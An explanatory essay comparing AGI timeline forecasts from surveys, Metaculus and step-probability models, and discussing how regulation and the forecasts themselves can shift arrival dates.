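In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 50% chance that it would exist by 2047. Grace's team told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who expected a war over Taiwan had to ignore it. Respondents had to decide whether a strict law on AI training would also count as a disruption.

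The survey asked other researchers, chosen at random, about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median was 2116, 69 years later than the first group's, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. The gap seems to come mostly from the wording. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to full automation also requiring economic deployment, but the survey told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues also report that, even with a single definition, different ways of asking can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, which is longer than the delay from most of the policies examined so far.

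The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves policy out of its forecasts. It asks when AI would match the best human professionals at virtually all mental work if progress were as fast as technically feasible. In January 2026 its leader, Kokotajlo, estimated about 2030. A government can use such a date to see how much time there would be if nobody acted. But the condition no longer fully holds, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. If AI reaches that level later than forecast, the group could reasonably say that the forecast's condition was not met.

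The Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of experts in June 2026 that defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median date was 2050. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be roughly 40% (half of 80%), so the date by which AGI is as likely as not would be later. The assumption excludes scenarios where a ban lasts all century but includes those where a ban lasts until 2060.

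Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, attaches no such condition, so its users have to allow for laws, wars and anything else that could affect the date. Its two main questions have precise tests. "Weakly general AI" must pass a written Turing test, do well on school mathematics and learn an old video game. The stronger system must also assemble a model car, among other things. These tests make it possible to settle the questions, but Sarma and colleagues think they also make the forecast dates earlier, because doing a few specific tasks is easier than achieving AGI as most people understand it.

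| Source | What must exist | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI that matches the best professionals at virtually all mental work | Progress as fast as technically feasible | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A stronger system with robotic skills | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
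| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than leading professionals in non-physical occupations | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for expert forecasters |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Feasibility only | 2116 |

The average of these dates, using the institute's figure for experts, is about 2050, or 2037 without the last row. Neither year is a forecast, because a system might meet the first definition decades before the last, and because some of the dates allow for restrictive laws while others exclude them. To produce dates that could be combined, everyone would have to answer the same question twice, once assuming a particular law and once assuming no law.

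The changes in these forecasts may be more informative than the dates themselves. In 2020, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 2070, but by early 2026 they expected it in 2033. The AI Impacts date moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Forecasts that ignore major disruptions moved in the same direction as forecasts that include them, so the main reason was probably better AI, not a growing belief that governments wouldn't restrict it. But the groups read the same news and often know each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

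### Multiplying in the chance of derailment

Few forecasters quantify the effect of regulation, but Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders do in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They divide its arrival into ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones succeed.

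| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| They invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
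| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply a 1.06% chance of completing all five technical steps by a 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments, which gives their estimate of 0.4%. They therefore think that a project on course to succeed would still miss the deadline 62% of the time because of politics, accidents or bad luck. Their conclusion hardly depends on these derailments, though, because the technical steps alone reduce the chance of success to about 1%.

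| Change to the estimates | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Regulation certainly does not derail it | 0.6% |
| Regulation is twice as likely to derail it | 0.2% |
| The cost step rises from 16% to 80% | 2.0% |
| Every technical step rises to 90% | 22% |
| Every technical step rises to 90%, and regulation certainly does not derail it | 32% |

Regulation changes the probability by 0.2 percentage points for someone who accepts the forecast's low technical estimates and by ten points for someone who is confident about the technology. Progress since 2023 is a reason to raise the technical estimates, since the time horizon of the best systems has grown from minutes to many hours, although this is little evidence about robots.

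Critics object to multiplying the probabilities of events that depend on each other. The multiplication is valid if forecasters estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded, but this is hard to do. For example, somebody who knew that AI could learn faster than humans should expect far more investment in chips and a much better chance of low running costs. If forecasters raise the later probabilities too little, a long list of steps will make almost any outcome look impossible.

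The chance of avoiding all five derailments depends heavily on how often they would happen together. If their probabilities (30%, 10%, 30%, 10% and 5%) were estimated without taking account of one another, that chance could be anywhere from 15% to 70%. It would be 15% if no two derailments ever happened together, because their probabilities add up to 85%, and 70% if they overlapped as much as possible. A war over Taiwan would probably bring a depression and new export bans, so multiplying separate estimates would count some of the same bad futures twice.

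Dependence between the steps can also make success less likely. An AI that learns faster than people would frighten governments more than today's models do, so technical progress could make laws that derail development more likely. The 70% estimate is supposed to allow for this, but nobody has observed how governments react to such an AI.

Whether a delay counts as "derailment" also depends on when the technology would otherwise have arrived. A five-year ban would push AGI due in 2040 past the 2043 cutoff, but AGI due in 2030 would still arrive well before it. Regulation therefore has no fixed chance of derailing AGI. A better model would first estimate a range of dates without restrictions, then adjust them for the delays, slowdowns and caps that different laws might cause.

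### Forecasts that change the date

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and we cannot predict what we will discover. Anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. His argument is a serious problem for a predicted singularity date that depends on AI methods nobody has invented.

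Forecasters can reply that they predict the amount of progress, not the specific discoveries. Computing grew cheaper for decades, roughly as expected, although nobody knew in advance how engineers would achieve it. But von Foerster's population curve also predicted amounts, and it did not account for the contraceptive pill and modern intrauterine devices, which came into use at about the time he published it. Popper himself accepted conditional predictions.

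Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. The prediction was self-defeating because it helped persuade workers to form unions, which slowed or prevented the decline. In 1948, Merton described the opposite case, in which a rumour that a sound bank is failing causes a panic that ruins it.

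In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Fisher and Severini report that within two weeks the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed several steps towards global governance of AI, which he presented as a response to the statement. This shows that a forecast can change what officials say, but not that any AI model arrived later as a result.

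Computer scientists have studied the problem mathematically under the name performative prediction. In a 2020 paper of that title, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues looked for predictions that remain accurate after people respond to them. Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, and that governments cause one year of delay for every year by which the published forecast falls short of 2050:

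| Published forecast | Delay governments cause | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 years | 2050 |
| 2040 | 10 years | 2040 |
| 2050 | None | 2030 |

A forecaster who publishes 2030, the correct date for a world without intervention, is wrong by 20 years because governments respond to the forecast and delay arrival until 2050. Only a forecast of 2040 comes true. If the forecaster kept replacing the published date with the resulting arrival date, the forecast would alternate between 2030 and 2050 forever. If governments responded half as strongly, the same procedure would settle near 2037. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated correction leads to a stable prediction if people respond to it weakly enough. A program that predicts traffic can correct itself every day, but AGI will first arrive only once, so a forecaster would have to know the strength of the political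 response beforehand.

A forecast of AGI in 2030 might delay AGI by alarming governments or bring it forward by exciting investors, and probably does some of both. At a conference in Vienna marking von Foerster's doomsday, researchers discussed whether warnings prevent disasters or make them worse. Hindustan Times cites the ozone layer as a success, because warnings about the damage led to international limits on pollution. But warnings that AI could cripple a country's infrastructure have also convinced people that AI would give its owners an overwhelming advantage, which strengthened the case for investing in it.

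Hindustan Times suggests that a warning works best when its consequences are credible and there is a known way to prevent them. Governments could see evidence of damage to the ozone layer and knew which chemicals to restrict. They do not agree on the dangers of AI or how to prevent them, so an alarming date may lead to more spending before it leads to a treaty.

### What forecasters can still offer

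Forecasters can give a range of dates, as long as it allows for the chance that their model is wrong. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years measured only how well his population curve fitted past data, and left out the much larger risk that the curve would stop applying. A range for AGI that allows only for different rates of progress has the same fault if a treaty, a war or a lasting technical obstacle could stop progress altogether.

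They can also give separate dates for separate policies and leave readers to judge how likely each policy is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035 without restrictions and a 20% chance with a treaty that limits training. A reader who thinks the treaty has a 30% chance should put the overall probability at

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%.

A forecaster might give the singularity a 70% chance of arriving by a certain date without a treaty restricting AI, and a 20% chance with one. A reader who accepts both estimates but gives the treaty a 60% chance should put the overall probability at 40%. If the forecaster's overall probability is different, the two disagree about diplomacy, not AI. If governments sign the treaty, only the 20% estimate can be checked against later events.

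Short-range forecasts are easier to trust because people can check them. Metaculus has a good record on resolved questions, most of which concern the near future. Forecasters could estimate how many AI chips will exist in two years, whether Congress will pass a particular bill, or how long a paused training run will take to restart. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing and investment fairly robust signals, and predicted dates for AGI weak ones. By "robust" they mean consistent and independent, so even robust trends may not reveal when AGI will arrive.

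Von Foerster's curve shows that the rate of change is the most useful thing to watch. If a law, a chip shortage or harder problems lengthened the doubling time of AI's time horizon, the best systems would keep setting records, just as world population was still ahead of his forecast in 1987. But forecasters who tracked the doubling time could revise their predicted dates long before those dates passed.
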